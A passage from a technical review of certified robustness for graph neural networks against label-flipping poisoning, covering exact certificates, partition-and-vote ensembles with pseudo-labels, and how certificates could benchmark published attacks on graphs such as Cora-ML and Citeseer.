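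The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Most of the plateaus lie between 40 and 50 percent, the GCN and SGC settle at almost the same level on Polblogs although SGC needs more flips to reach it, and the ratio collapses at a budget of 50 percent. The steady decline on Citeseer fits less well. Checking whether the surviving predictions all belong to one class would test the explanation.

If this explanation is right, the height of the plateau depends on having two classes. With seven classes, a model that predicts a single class would keep far fewer of its predictions, and accuracy could fall for longer. That would agree with the experiments on the full Cora-ML graph, where a GCN's accuracy under attack fell at every step up to 30 percent.

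The plateau also affects which budgets are useful for comparing attacks on a two-class graph. On Polblogs with a budget of 20 percent, a mediocre attack on a GCN may reach the floor of 42 percent and tie with the best possible attack. Differences in strength should be easier to see with a budget of one or two flips.

### Rankings of architectures

Exact certificates compare models more fairly than attacks do, because an attack may suit one model better than another. Sabanayagam and colleagues ranked eight architectures by their certified ratios, averaging the ranks over all budgets below 100 percent. On the two-class Cora-ML graph, SGC came first with an average rank of 1.86. On the two-class Citeseer graph, SGC came seventh with 6.71, and GraphSAGE, a GNN that treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours', came first. They conclude that no architecture is the most robust on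 every graph.

SGC ranked above the GCN on every graph in that comparison, so dropping the ReLU seems to help, or at least not to hurt. Adding layers to networks with skip connections, which feed earlier representations into later layers, brought little benefit and sometimes reduced robustness. Higher graph density and homophily improved robustness at small budgets but reduced it at large ones.

Many of the differences between models are uncertain, even though every certificate is exact. The results don't depend on the attacker's skill, but they still depend on which nodes are labeled and which are tested. On the real graphs, the collective certificates covered only 50 random test nodes, so each node changes the result by two percentage points. On Cora-ML with a 10 percent budget, SGC led the GCN by 7.6 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.3 points. On Polblogs at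 the same budget, SGC's lead was 47.2 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

### The limit on the number of labels

The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. The collective program for 20 labels and 50 test nodes has 110 of these variables. Solving it for the two-class Cora-ML graph took 4.2 hours on average, and up to three days in rare cases. With $K$ classes and $m$ labels, even a per-node certificate needs $3Km + K - 1$ yes-or-no variables, or 2,946 for the usual 140 labels on the full Cora-ML graph.

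Sabanayagam and colleagues found that this exact program took too long on the full graph, so they used a faster version. It finds the lowest score the attacker can give the predicted class and the highest score for each of the others, allowing the full budget each time. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the prediction is safe. On Citeseer, the faster version came within 0.6 points of the exact result in every case they compared. On Cora-ML, it still took about 20 minutes per node, so certifying the roughly 2,700 unlabelled nodes one after another would take more than five weeks.

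Gosch and colleagues put the limit of the exact method at 100 to 200 training labels. The faithful evaluation's pool of 280 labels exceeds that limit, and a collective certificate for this pool would be even harder to compute.

### Splitting the labels and taking a vote

A different kind of certificate avoids analysing training at all. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced it for images, and Gosch and colleagues adapted it to graphs. For label poisoning it works as follows:

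1. Assign every label to one of $k$ parts, using a fixed function of the node's features.
2. Train one GNN per part, using that part's labels and the whole graph.
3. Let the $k$ models vote on each test node. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

The assignment doesn't depend on the labels' values, so an attacker can't move a label into another part by changing it. Each flip therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

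Suppose ten models vote on a paper's topic. Six choose theory, two choose neural networks, and the other two choose different topics. The worst a flip can do is move one vote from theory to neural networks, which narrows the lead from four votes to two. A second flip ties them at four votes each. The class with the lower number wins a tie, so the prediction is safe against two flips if that class is theory, but only one if it is neural networks.

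In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction can't change as long as the number of flips is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}_{c'<c}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise. The division by two reflects the fact that a moved vote counts twice, once as a loss for the winner and once as a gain for the rival.

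Even a unanimous vote is safe against at most $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ flips. Certifying more flips requires more parts, which leaves fewer labels in each. If a part has $s$ labels on average, the training set has $ks$ labels, and the largest budget for which the method can guarantee anything is

$$\frac{k/2}{ks} = \frac{1}{2s}$$

as a share of those labels. With ten labels per part, that is 5 percent, however large the graph is. To guarantee even one prediction at a 30 percent budget, the parts would need fewer than two labels each, though Cora-ML has seven classes.

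### Pseudo-labels

Splitting the labels this way works well for image datasets because they have many labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 parts still gets 50 labels, and half of the test images are classified correctly and would stay so if 392 labels were flipped. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues had only 843 labels to split into 80 parts, which is why the vote was about 40 percent accurate even without an attack.

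The method makes up for the shortage of labels with pseudo-labels, which are predicted classes that a model then treats as labels. Within each part, label propagation first spreads the few real labels along the graph's edges, and the method adds the 50 highest-scoring nodes for each class to the part's training set. A GNN trained on this larger set then adds another 50 per class. A false label can produce many false pseudo-labels, but they all stay within its own part, so the rule for counting votes still holds.

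Pseudo-labels raised the ensemble's clean accuracy to between 70 and 80 percent in most cases, close to the 78.8 percent of a single GCN trained on all the labels. They also raised certified accuracy, because better models agree more often, which widens the margin of the vote. They did not raise the cap on the number of flips that can be certified. All guarantees still end at 40 flips (4.7 percent of the training labels) with 80 parts on Cora-ML, and at 250 flips (4.2 percent) with 500 parts on Pubmed.

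The method depends on neighbours sharing a class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when 60 percent of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70 percent did. On a graph such as Actor, where the figure is 22 percent, label propagation would mostly spread wrong labels.

Gosch and colleagues also compared their per-node guarantees with those of the exact method on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With a 5 percent budget, certified accuracy was 66.5 percent for the ensemble and 68.7 percent for the exact method, a difference well within the spread. With a 10 percent budget, the ensemble's was higher, at 36.2 percent compared with 32.6 percent. An incomplete certificate can beat an exact one here because the two describe different models. The exact method found the true per-node robustness of one very wide network, and the ensemble was somewhat more robust than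 that network.

### Tighter and larger certificates

The voting rule assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote, which is pessimistic when each model has many labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead uses the actual number of flips each model can withstand, then finds the combination of votes that an attacker can change with the fewest flips.

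On CIFAR-10 with strongly regularised models, the prediction for the median correctly classified image withstood 219 label flips with ten parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. With ten parts, the plain voting rule could never guarantee robustness to more than five flips. If the advantage of using fewer parts carries over to graphs, a few parts with 100 labels each might give better guarantees than 80 parts with ten labels each, and the models would need fewer pseudo-labels.

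The same work removes the exponential cost for some models. If the SVM's constant $C$ is small enough that

$$C\,\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1,$$

every training node gets the same weight, $\alpha_i = C$, whatever its label. The inner training problem disappears, and sorting the labels by influence gives the exact answer for each test point. With this method, some CIFAR-10 predictions remained provably safe after 1,000 flips, 2 percent of the training labels. But a small $C$ can cost clean accuracy, the result is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the experiments cover images rather than graphs. It is also a per-node method, so it doesn't replace the collective certificate.

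Giving every label the same weight can make a model fragile when labels are scarce, which may explain the extreme fragility on Citeseer. The GCN there used $C = 0.0001$, which meets the condition if the average similarity between labelled nodes is below about 80 for every node. In that case, the model adds up a test node's similarity to the 20 labelled nodes of each class and picks the class with the largest total. If all the similarities are nearly equal, so are the totals, and moving one label from the winning class to a rival can easily reverse their order.

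Sosnin and colleagues drop the assumption of infinite width. They put every step of gradient training, the choice of poisoned data and the final test into a single optimisation program, and its solution is the exact worst case for an ordinary model. The method is limited in scale, and they have demonstrated it only for small linear models. The guarantee also holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data.

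### Certificates as a yardstick for attacks

The attack studies and the certificates describe different defenders, so their numbers can't be substituted directly into the inequality at the start of this section. The table compares the set-ups for Cora-ML.

| | Faithful evaluation of attacks | Exact collective certificate | Partition certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GCN with 64 hidden units | Infinitely wide GNN | Vote of 80 GCNs with 8 hidden units |
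| Classes | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Training labels | 140 (5% of nodes) | 20 (1.6%) | 843 (30%) |
| Settings | Tuned on poisoned labels | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance |
| When training stops | Early, using poisoned labels | At the optimum | After 200 rounds |

According to Sabanayagam and colleagues, the gap between a real network's scores and the SVM's shrinks as the network gets wider, in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. This expression is 0.52 for 64 hidden units and 0.014 for a million. But it leaves out a constant that nobody has calculated, so the result gives no usable guarantee for a GCN of ordinary size.

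Poisoned labels can mislead a defender about which settings to use. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose $C$ by cross-validation and then held it constant while the attacker changed the labels. A defender who repeats the cross-validation on poisoned labels may choose a different $C$, and the certificate doesn't cover a model trained with that value.

The partition method could cover tuning and early stopping, because its proof allows any repeatable training procedure that uses only one part's labels. In the experiments, each model already used half of its own labels to choose which training round to keep. With ten labels per part, this leaves few for tuning. Tuning all the models on a shared validation set would break the guarantee, because one false validation label could change many votes.

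The higher label rate makes the partition results look stronger than they would be in the attack studies' setting. There, 140 training labels at ten per part give 14 parts and a cap of seven flips. The cap is still 5 percent of the labels, but a vote among 14 models can tolerate much less disagreement.

An upper bound on robustness is missing as well. Gosch and colleagues attacked their ensembles only with false edges. They computed these edges for a single GCN, and the attack did little damage. They consider designing attacks for such ensembles an open problem. Without a strong label attack on the same ensemble, nobody can tell whether its true robustness is close to the guarantee or far above it.

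Researchers could use the exact certificate to measure how close published attacks come to the worst case if they ran those attacks on the models it covers. The linear surrogate attack, LafAK and the maximum gradient attack could each choose label flips for the two-class Cora-ML graph, and the collective program would compute the largest number of predictions that any attack could change. The difference between this maximum and the number each attack changed would show how far the attack was from optimal, which can't be learned by comparing attacks with each other.

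At this size, the test can use exhaustive search instead of the certificate. Such a search is usually impractical beyond one or two flips, but 20 labels with two classes allow only 60,459 attacks of up to six flips. If an SVM with 20 training nodes takes a millisecond to train, a computer can try them all in about a minute. There are 1,350 attacks of up to three flips, and training an ordinary GCN once on each would take just under four hours, even at the 10.2 seconds per run needed for the full graph.
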